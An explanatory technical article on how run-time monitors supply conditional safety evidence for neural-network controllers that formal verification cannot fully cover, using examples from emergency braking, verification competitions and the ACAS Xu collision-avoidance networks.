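# Run-time monitors as conditional evidence for learning-enabled controllers that formal verification cannot fully cover

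## Proofs that hold only under conditions, and monitors that check the conditions

A learning-enabled controller contains a trained component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour came from data or trial and error rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such controllers steer cars, drones, aircraft and robots. One way to gain confidence in them before they go into service is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually produced with a software tool, that a model of the system satisfies a precise property in every case the proof covers. When a controller contains a neural network, the proof usually covers fewer cases than the machine will meet.

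A run-time monitor is a partial remedy. It observes the running system and reports whether a stated condition holds, in this case the condition under which the controller was proved safe. If the condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a simpler, better-assured fallback controller or manoeuvre takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists emergency braking, a safe hover and restricted-speed operation among its examples. The paper adds that the fallback need not match the learned controller's abilities, but only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

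### Automatic braking as a running example

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an automatic emergency brake in a driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from a camera image. A second component, trained by trial and error, turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking command. The car slows, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats, so the controller, car and sensors form a closed loop. An error in one distance estimate changes the car's speed and position when the camera takes the next image. A good score on a fixed set of test images therefore does not show that the car will stop in time.

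A safety property is a statement that is either true or false of a whole run of the system. In the definition that Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use, a system satisfies the property only if every possible run does. For a later version of the emergency brake, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, chose the obvious property: the car's speed must reach zero before its distance to a stationary vehicle ahead does. They describe the car by two numbers, distance $d$ and speed $v$, which change twenty times a second:

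$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - a_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = 0.05 \text{ s}$$

The deceleration $a_k$ follows from the braking force that the network outputs. To prove the property for a patch of starting states, a tool computes a set that contains every state the car could reach from that patch and checks that the set includes no collision. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of collision-free test drives, because the next drive could still end in a collision.

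The camera is hard to include in a proof because nobody can specify mathematically which images a real road might produce. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a second network that generates an image from a distance and four extra inputs, which represent variation in the surroundings and are each confined to a narrow range. They accept that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

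They divided the range from 0 to 60 metres and 0 to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For one version of the controller, simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, the tool proved 2,669 cells safe, and 3,868 cells remained undecided. A newer method in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, leaving 2,752. A verification run can therefore end in three ways: proved, refuted (a counterexample exists) or unknown. The refuted and unknown cells form the unproven region. A car in that region is not necessarily in danger, because the tool may have failed to find a proof that exists.

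The result for the 2,669 cells is that the car stops in time if it starts in one of them and every image that reaches the controller is one the generator could have made.

### Contracts, and the simplest rule for joining them

In computer science, a contract is a claim that a component guarantees a property $P$ if an assumption $A$ holds, where $A$ restricts things outside the component's control. When a verification tool has proved $P$ under $A$, $A$ is a verification assumption. It may limit the starting states, the physics or how the sensors relate to the world.

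Contracts let engineers take a large proof apart. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, wanted to do this for vehicles that use neural networks for perception, because a proof about the whole vehicle at once looked hopeless. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ different values, and the picture is only one input. The simplest rule for splitting the work has two premises:

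$$\frac{M_1 \models A \rightarrow P \qquad\quad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}$$

Here $M_1$ is one part of the system, $M_2$ is everything that $M_1$ interacts with, $\models$ means "satisfies", and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the two running together. If $M_1$ delivers $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ makes $A$ hold, then the combined system satisfies $P$. (The 2018 paper misprints the second premise with $P$ where $A$ belongs, although the sentence around the formula has it right. Taken literally, the misprint would require $M_2$ to secure the whole property alone, and the assumption would do no work.)

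The paper's example is a car that must stop for a red light. $P$ requires that whenever the light is red, the car's speed falls to zero within three seconds. $M_1$ is the braking system plus the vehicle, and its contract is that the car stops within three seconds whenever the image classifier outputs "red". $M_2$ is the classifier, and $A$ is the claim that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red. The contract and $A$ together imply $P$. A realistic version would also include the distance to the light, which the paper leaves out for simplicity.

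Proving properties of brakes and vehicle motion is familiar work, but the classifier is harder because a tiny change to an image of a red light can flip the network's answer to green. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu expected to prove the classifier's contract only for images inside certain regions around known examples, so the proof would guarantee that the car stops only for red lights whose images fall inside a proven region. In their words, "the evidence we obtain from the analysis is *conditional*". They therefore called for "run-time guards" that detect inputs outside the proven conditions and trigger a fail-safe action, though they only proposed these guards, in a few lines of the paper.

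Conditional evidence, in this sense, is evidence that supports a safety claim only while a stated condition holds. The division of labour behind it is older than the phrase. For ordinary software, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, had already argued that developers cannot establish an assumption about a program's surroundings before anyone knows what those surroundings will be. They proposed to verify the guarantee before deployment and monitor the assumption afterwards, which turns the contract into

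$$(A \Rightarrow G) \;\wedge\; (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

where $G$ is the guarantee. The component either operates under its assumption and behaves as proved, or somebody hears about it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, rely even more heavily on the monitor. They study an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They regard a formal proof of the rule's second premise as infeasible because it would require a model of the network, the camera and the weather. Instead, they analyse only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and compute the weakest restriction on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. The monitor then checks the second premise at run time by comparing the network's actual outputs with that restriction.

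### Proof, observation, limited conclusion

All of these proposals share one pattern. Write $C$ for the condition, whatever it restricts:

1. Before deployment, engineers prove that $C$ implies $P$.
2. During operation, a monitor observes that $C$ holds now.
3. It follows that $P$ holds now, and nothing broader follows.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a more careful version that keeps the mathematical model and the physical machine apart:

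$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the model and $x$ is the material used to design it, such as training data. $\hat{G}$ is the guarantee that engineers proved about them. The real system is $w$, its environment is $e$, and $u$ combines $m$, $x$, $w$ and $e$. The assumption $A$ allows the guarantee to be applied to the real system. If $A$ fails, $\hat{G}$ is still a true theorem about the model, but it no longer guarantees anything about the real system.

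A monitor can only check a condition that someone has written down, so it matters whether and how papers state their assumptions. The field's record here is poor. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They found that the papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks at all.

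Even a well-stated condition can be hard to observe. To confirm that a braking car is in a proven cell, a monitor needs the true distance to the obstacle. The car uses a camera and a network because it cannot measure that distance directly. Radar might provide that measurement. In the taxiing case, Păsăreanu and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by restating the condition in terms of the network's outputs alone. The new condition is stricter, so it can rule out some safe behaviour.

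A monitor is itself software, so it can also fail. It can miss a violation, raising no alarm when the condition is broken, or it can raise a false alarm when the condition holds. Sokolsky and colleagues give a small example of a missed violation, in a program that computes the length of a journey from a list of satellite positions, one per line. If an upstream change removes the line breaks, one implementation reads the whole list as a single line, uses only the first position and outputs a wrong distance. Their monitor raises no alarm because it receives the data only after the input library has processed it, and the one position it receives is valid. They had checked beforehand that correctly formatted input never sets off an alarm, but that check rules out only false alarms, and missed violations matter more for safety.

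The word "now" in the third step also needs care, because the braking property covers the next several seconds and the monitor checks only the present. The monitor may confirm that the car is in a proven cell and that the latest image is acceptable, but it cannot check images the camera has not yet taken. If spray covers the lens a second later, the condition fails while the car is partway through its stop, and the fallback may not have enough road left.

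Engineers normally record this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a proof depends on an unexamined condition, that condition enters the argument as an unsupported assumption. A monitor gives the assumption some support, but how much depends on how well it detects violations.

### Three different things a monitor can check

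Engineers use the word "monitor" for devices that do quite different jobs, and mixing them up causes much confusion about what an alarm means.

A monitor may check the safety property itself. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines run-time monitoring this way, as observing the system's current state to determine whether it satisfies predefined specifications. A braking monitor that raised an alarm only when the gap reached zero would be too late to prevent a collision, so useful monitors of this type predict violations. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) forecast a car's path over a short horizon and calculate by what margin it will satisfy or violate the property. This requires no proof about the controller, but it assumes, among other things,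 error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and the obstacles.

For conditional evidence, a monitor's most important job is to check whether the condition of a proof holds. Zheng and colleagues describe such a monitor as the run-time counterpart of engineers' design-time obligations, and contrast it with a free-standing anomaly detector. An alarm from the monitor means that the proof no longer applies. The car may still be safe, but the monitor does not check that.

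Other monitors detect unusual inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos built one for their emergency brake. It scores how much each new image differs from the training images, compares the score with those of ordinary images that were set aside, and raises an alarm when recent images are too unusual too often. In their simulations, rain could distort the distance estimate badly enough to cause a collision, and the detector responded in less than a second with very few false alarms. The detector is useful, but its design does not connect an unusual image to a collision or to the failure of any particular proof. Ruchkin and colleagues note that if a detector flags an image of a stop sign as unusual, it is unclear how far that undermines a proof that the car will not crash.

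An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports distinguishing unusual inputs from unsafe behavior. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the strength of gravity and the length and mass of the pole. Under many of the changed settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were very unlikely compared with the training runs, yet the controller kept both within their safe limits. An alarm for unusual inputs would have correctly detected the change but wrongly suggested danger. Such an alarm may also miss real danger, as when a car on a dry road in good light is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast to stop.

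A single system can check both whether a proof's conditions hold and whether an action is safe, as long as its designers know which check does which job. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), an analysis before deployment identifies the inputs for which it can certify a robot's safety module. While the robot runs, a lightweight check determines whether the current input is one of them. If it is, the robot carries out the module's action directly. If not, a second mechanism checks the action itself and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

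## Why verification tools leave some behaviour unproven

To check a neural network $N$, a verification tool needs a precondition that limits the inputs and a description of the outputs that would be unacceptable. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as a search for an input $x$ such that

$$\text{Pre}(x) \;\wedge\; \text{Bad}(N(x))$$

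If the tool finds such an input, it reports SAT (for "satisfiable"), and the input is a counterexample that refutes the property. If it proves that no such input exists, it reports UNSAT, which means the network behaves correctly on every input that meets the precondition. The result is unknown if the tool runs out of time, crashes, or finishes with an estimate too rough to settle the question.

An unknown verdict is not evidence of danger, because tools usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If this set contains no unacceptable outputs, the tool has proved the property. If it does contain some, the network may never produce any of them. To refute the property, a tool needs an actual input, or an actual run of the system, that violates it. Even then, one counterexample refutes the property for a whole region,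 most of which may be safe.

VNN-COMP, an annual contest for these tools, penalises wrong answers but not missing ones. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an unknown or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect result.

### When the property is false

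Some behaviour stays unproven because it violates the property being checked. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares verification tools for closed-loop systems on a shared set of problems. One problem is an aircraft system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Nine small networks produce the advice, and the safety property requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. The advice permits several accelerations, and whether the tools can prove the property depends on which one the pilot chooses and on the initial climb rate. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the tools prove the property for initial climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and refute it for −25.5 and −28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, they prove it only for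 −19.5.

Testing can miss such failures: Corsi and colleagues refuted five navigation agents that had not collided once in 100 random trials.

Even a refutation can be doubtful near the boundary of a property. Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, so the same input can violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the requirements within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. For 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the precondition exactly. A counterexample whose output qualifies only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ still earns points but no longer overturns another tool's proof.

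### A network whose output is always zero

A very small network is enough to produce an unknown verdict. Take one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and feed it to two identical neurons. Each applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network subtracts one neuron's output from the other's:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$$

The output is zero for every input. Suppose an engineer wants a proof of something weaker, that $|f(x)| \le 0.5$.

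Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of over-approximation, replaces each quantity with its lowest and highest possible values. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, each neuron's output lies in $[0, 1]$. The difference between two intervals runs from the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, up to the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second:

$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1, 1]$$

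This range extends beyond 0.5, so the verdict is unknown. The calculation leaves out the fact that both neurons receive the same input. An output of 1 would require one neuron to produce 1 while its twin produces 0, which cannot happen.

Splitting the input at 0 and 0.5 rescues the proof:

| Input piece | Output of each neuron | Computed difference |
|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 0]$ | $[0, 0]$ | $[0, 0]$ |
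| $[0, 0.5]$ | $[0, 0.5]$ | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | $[0.5, 1]$ | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |

Every piece now satisfies the property. But interval arithmetic returns $[-w, w]$ on every piece of width $w$ to the right of zero. A proof that $|f(x)| \le 0.01$ would need 100 pieces between 0 and 1, and no finite number of pieces would prove that the output is exactly zero.

Better methods bound each neuron with straight lines in $x$ instead of with fixed numbers. On $[-1, 1]$,

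$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves $\frac{1}{2}$ whatever $x$ is, so $|f(x)| \le 0.5$ follows without splitting. This result depends on the slope of the lower line, since a flat line at zero is also a valid lower bound but would bring the estimate at $x = 1$ back up to 1. If the tool splits at zero, each neuron becomes linear on either side, and the difference is exactly zero.

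α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines these ideas on a large scale in a strategy called branch and bound. It bounds the whole network with linear functions and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### How the cases multiply

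Three pieces were enough for one input. If each of $n$ inputs needs three pieces, there are $3^n$ boxes to check. That is 81 boxes for four inputs and 531,441 for twelve, the number of state variables in a standard drone model. A 32-by-32 greyscale image has 1,024 inputs, one per pixel, so the number of boxes has 489 digits.

Practical tools split unevenly and only where it helps. In the annual ARCH-COMP comparison for 2026, reported by Sasaki and colleagues, the tool CROWN-Reach split a drone's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour to prove its property. A tool can also split on neurons instead of inputs. A neuron that is always on or always off within the region being checked adds no cases, but each neuron that could be either doubles the number of cases, so 50 such neurons allow about $10^{15}$ combinations.

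There may be no fast way to verify every neural network. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Corsi and colleagues note. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, becomes extremely slow in the worst case. A set of test networks that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to VNN-COMP helps to explain why. Each network encodes a logical formula, with one input per true-or-false variable. One output reaches 1 if the formula is true, and another rises above zero if any input is neither 0 nor 1. A tool that could verify all such networks quickly could also quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true.

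A monitor that checks whether an input lies in a proven region needs a map of the safe regions, so a single verdict is not enough. Finding all the safe regions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Corsi and colleagues therefore accept a map that omits some safe inputs, so part of the unproven region is safe behaviour that would take too much computation to identify.

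Worst-case theorems do not predict how often a tool will fail in practice. Konstantin Kaulen measured how often α,β-CROWN timed out on six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make robustness provable. For each test image, the tool tried to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could make the classifier label it wrongly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, or 5%. For the worst of the six networks, it proved the property for 60% of the images and timed out on 14%. The property was refuted for the other 25% or so, including images that the network misclassified without any change.

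### Pushing a set of states around the loop

So far the network has run only once. In a closed loop, its output changes the state of the machine, the new state becomes the next input, and an estimate that was slightly too large becomes the starting point for another. Akinwande and colleagues, in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \varepsilon\big)\,\delta$$

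where $x_t$ is the state, $F$ the physics, $u$ the network's command, $B$ the way the command acts on the machine, $\varepsilon$ a bounded disturbance and $\delta$ the length of the step. Forward reachability analysis applies this equation to a whole set of states at once. In its simplest form the set is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each state variable:

1. Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state.
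2. Bound the network's commands over the entire box.
3. Bound the physics over the same box, replacing curved functions with simpler ones above and below them.
4. Combine these bounds, allow for the worst disturbance, and draw a new box around every state that could result.
5. Check that the new box contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

If every box up to the last step passes, no run of the model is unsafe at any of those steps. This does not cover later times or the moments between steps. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) cover the moments between steps by enclosing the states that the system goes through between two commands. They can also extend the proof to all future time if, at some point, the new set of states lies entirely inside the previous one.

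To see how the error grows, suppose a car brakes in proportion to its speed, losing 5% of it in each step of 0.05 seconds: $v_{k+1} = v_k - 0.05\,v_k$. Its starting speed is between 10 and 10.3 metres per second. The car brakes harder at higher speeds, so the possible speeds converge, and after 50 steps their spread has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.02 metres per second. But suppose the tool bounds speed and braking separately. As with the twin neurons, it loses the connection between the two, so it has to allow for the highest speed occurring with the weakest braking, and vice versa. The computed spread then grows by 5% per step and reaches 3.4 metres per second, about 150 times the real one.

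The shape used to enclose the possible states adds further error. If the real states form a thin, tilted strip, a box around the strip has empty corners, and the next step treats those corners as possible states. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that this "wrapping error" is why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, beat their own tool on problems with turning vehicles.

The remedy is to carry formulas across several steps instead of computing a new box after each one. For the braking car, the formula $v_{50} = 0.95^{50}\,v_0$ gives the exact spread. But with a neural network in the loop, each extra step adds another copy of the network to the formula. For the image-based emergency brake, Cai and colleagues managed only three steps at a time. Akinwande and colleagues use boxes by default and switch to formulas where the boxes fail.

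Sometimes most of the looseness in a verifier's bounds comes from approximating the physics rather than the network. This was true of the small controllers in the twelve standard problems that Akinwande and colleagues tried. Their algorithm could split either a neuron or a range of states, and it never split a neuron. In one controller with 500 neurons, only seven could be either on or off during the first pass.

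Another limit is theoretical. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with abrupt switches between modes. No algorithm can give the right answer for every such system, however long it runs. This does not rule out a proof about a particular car over the next three seconds. For short, fixed horizons, the usual obstacles are loose bounds and computing time.

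### What current tools can prove

Akinwande and colleagues tested their branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, on twelve problem instances from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP. The systems have between 2 and 12 state variables and run for 10 to 50 steps. The required property holds in eight instances, and CLIPPER proved it in six. It could not determine whether the property holds for a drone with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with 4, and no other tool in the comparison did either.

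CLIPPER did not need to analyse the network for some of the emergency brake's undecided cells. In these cells, the obstacle is farther away than the car could roll if only drag slowed it, so the cell is safe whatever the network does.

Another way to limit accumulated error is to work from both ends of the time horizon. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, push the starting states forward for most of the horizon and trace the unsafe states backward for the last few steps. If the two sets do not meet, the system is safe. To prove that the system reaches a goal, they instead check that the forward set fits inside a set of states from which the system is certain to reach it.

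The combined method was tested on three systems, each with three sizes of controller. For a simple car model with four state variables and a 1,000-neuron controller, run for 50 steps, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. The combined method took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoids the unsafe states and 385 seconds to prove that it reaches its goal. On an easy problem with a moving cart, the combined method was slower than forward analysis. On an aircraft model with six state variables, it was up to 1.75 times as fast at proving that the aircraft avoids unsafe states, but slower at proving that it reaches its goal. Forward analysis of the aircraft took between 1.6 and 2 hours to cover ten steps, or one second of motion.

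ARCH-COMP 2026 is broader and covers four tools and twelve benchmark systems. The table shows some of Sasaki and colleagues' results for three of the tools.

| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
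| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Drone | 12 | 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted in 7 s | refuted in 6 s | refuted in 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

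Whether a case is "unknown" depends on the tool. CORA proved the drone's property in 33 seconds, but JuliaReach could not prove it. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the docking problem has only four and nobody has solved it. Its safety rule is a speed limit that changes with the distance between the two spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule for the failure. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set of reachable states "explodes over time".

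A tool that fails on the full problem can often prove the same property for a smaller range of starting conditions. JuliaReach proved the docking property after halving the range of starting velocities. It also proved the drone property after shrinking the range of each of six starting variables a hundredfold, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume. CORA's table lists a cart that balances a pole as verified, but the proof covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as the problem specifies. A monitor that relied on any of these proofs would have to check that the system starts within the smaller range.

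The four tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged from 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. By comparison, VNN-COMP, which tests networks outside any closed loop, includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Closed-loop proofs are therefore still far from covering the large vision networks that a car or aircraft might use, unless engineers simplify the problem first.

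Those simplifications can change the verdict. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, and four of the twelve properties fail in that version. Tools at ARCH-COMP 2026 proved three of those four with continuous motion. Another tool at the competition, immrax, refuted one of the three, a pendulum property, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. Each verdict can be correct for the model that the tool used, but a real machine may not match either model.

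### Inputs nobody can specify, and parts that change

Nobody can write a precondition that covers every image a real road might produce, so more computing power would not help with camera images. Researchers usually write a narrower precondition instead. Many VNN-COMP problems allow small changes to the pixels of one image. Another set covers camera movements in a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The image generator in the emergency-brake study allows more variation, but only of the kinds it has learned.

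Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do not model images. They assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus a bounded error, $\hat{x} = x + e$, and look for the worst error within the bound. This replaces the difficulty with images with an assumption about the size of the error. They argue that this loses no generality, since engineers can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. That is true, but engineers have to choose the bound before they have seen those errors. If the bound is too small, the proof may not apply on the road. If it is very large, the tool has to account for very inaccurate state estimates and may prove very little.

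A proof also applies to only one exact set of network weights. If the manufacturer retrains the network after deployment, the old verdicts no longer apply, even in regions where nobody intended a change. Kresse and colleagues warn that retraining modifies a controller globally and can introduce new failures. Running the tool again may not restore the proof quickly, or at all. The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture and task but differ in training. CORA needed 2 seconds for one and almost 7 minutes for the other, and JuliaReach could verify only one of them.

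## Monitors that check whether the current input lies in a proven region

If a tool has proved a network correct on most inputs but not all, engineers can still use the network where the proof holds. They need a list of the inputs without a proof, and a component that checks the list before every decision. The slow work happens before deployment:

1. Choose the range of inputs that the system has to handle and cut it into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every input.
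2. Run a verification tool on each box.
3. Store every box for which the verdict was refuted or unknown.

The running system then repeats two quick steps on every control cycle:

4. Check whether the current input falls in a stored box.
5. If it does not, use the network's output. If it does, use the fallback.

The monitor consists of the stored list and the check in step 4. Engineers put every doubtful box on the list, accepting false alarms from safe boxes to avoid missing violations in unsafe ones.

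An input outside the range chosen in step 1 lies in none of the stored unproven boxes, so step 5 would pass it to the network even though nobody has verified anything there. The monitor therefore has to check the range as well. Engineers could store the proven boxes instead, and then an out-of-range input would fail the check automatically, but that list is much longer when most boxes have a proof.

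### A collision-avoidance system with a safety net

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it considers a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which requires no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The original design reads the advisory from precomputed lookup tables, which take up about 4 gigabytes. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

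Researchers therefore compressed the tables into 45 small neural networks, which only approximate them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with the tables. Where the table gives "clear of conflict", the networks agreed with it on 92% to 99% of states. Where the table calls for a turn, they agreed on only 57% to 70%. Most states need no turn, so an average over all states hides the lower agreement on turns.

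Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but restricted where the aircraft may use them. In their design, a network passes on a box $l$ if

$$\text{decisions}_{NN}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{LUT}(l)$$

The left side contains every advisory that the network can output anywhere in the box, and the right side contains the advisories that the lookup table (LUT) gives for the box. The box edges follow the table's grid, so every corner is a table entry. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must output "strong left" throughout the box.

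The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. In the other 13%, the network may output any of the corners' advisories at any point. If the advisory is "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network passes with either one anywhere in the box. This is defensible because the grid does not show exactly where the border between advisories runs, but it makes "agreement" looser in these boxes.

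When a box fails, a safety net stores the part of the original table that covers that box. A small check module switches to the stored part whenever the current situation falls in the box. The aircraft therefore falls back on the reference design itself, but stores only the parts it needs.

For each of three network designs, Damour and colleagues verified 304,000 boxes in two passes. DeepPoly, a fast tool that can return only "proved" or "unknown", took 14 to 16 minutes. Two exact solvers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had not proved. DeepPoly worked well where one advisory was clearly better than the others. The boxes that were slow to verify were in the areas where the system orders a turn, which is also where a wrong answer is most dangerous.

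Each box has three dimensions, so storing its lower and upper limits takes 24 bytes. Other researchers' earlier networks left 974 kilobytes of failures, which works out to about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. The two new designs each left about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes.

Other figures imply more failures. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 and 39 kilobytes for the new designs, which would mean thousands of failed boxes. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, lists three more networks that failed on 6% to 10% of the 304,000 boxes. Storing even 10% of the boxes would take less than a megabyte, so memory is not the difficulty at this scale.

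### What the boxes leave out

The 304,000 boxes describe only the intruder's distance, direction and heading. Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, because the advisories for slower aircraft are similar. This is a plausible engineering judgement that the proof does not cover.

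The check module cannot detect the difference either, because it compares only three numbers with the stored boxes, and the speeds are not among them. At other speeds, it may treat a box as proven when no proof applies. Another monitor would have to check the speeds.

Engineers can add the speeds to the boxes, but this increases the number of boxes from 304,000 to 36.8 million. The table has 12 values for each speed, which makes 11 intervals per aircraft and 121 combinations. ANITI reports that 29 days of computing proved 93.4% of the boxes for one network. For the earlier networks, the job takes more than a year. The 2.4 million boxes without a proof would need about 97 megabytes at 40 bytes each, which is still a large saving on 4 gigabytes but far more than 4 kilobytes.

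The table itself must also be right. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a table from the airliner version of the system, which tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each advisory, they proved from which positions and speeds a pilot can follow it without a near collision, then compared these safe regions with all 648.6 billion points in the table. Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the points lay outside the safe region for the table's advisory although a better advisory was available. With an immediate reaction, the figure was 2.4%, or more than 15 billion points.

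In one of them, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above descends at the same rate. Without intervention, the two would swap altitudes before they met. Following the table's instruction not to climb, the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into its path. The developers traced the fault largely to a poor estimate of horizontal timing and began improving it.

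The comparison behind the 2.3% counts every grid point equally, however rare the situation, so the figure is not an accident rate. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and straight flight, and it treats each advisory as final, although the real system would correct many of these advisories later.

Boniol and colleagues checked ACAS Xu's own tables against ten properties that other researchers had published for the networks, such as what the system should advise about a distant or slow intruder. Four of the ten fail in at least one of the five tables, although earlier researchers had proved several of them for some of the networks. Where a table violates a property, a network that disagrees with the table may be giving the better advice, and the safety net would overrule the network.

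### Checking every grid point, or dropping the network

Christensen and colleagues built newer safety nets for two simplified, open-source counterparts of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored each mistake, so they needed neither boxes nor a verification tool. This was feasible because the tables have only about 2.2 million points for turns and 36.5 million for climbs and descents. The networks were right at 99.65% and 97.77% of the points, respectively. With the stored corrections, the two systems take up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes, and a decision takes less than 60 microseconds on a desktop computer. A less accurate network would need more corrections, but this would not weaken the guarantee. The full standards cover far more situations, so a production version would be much larger.

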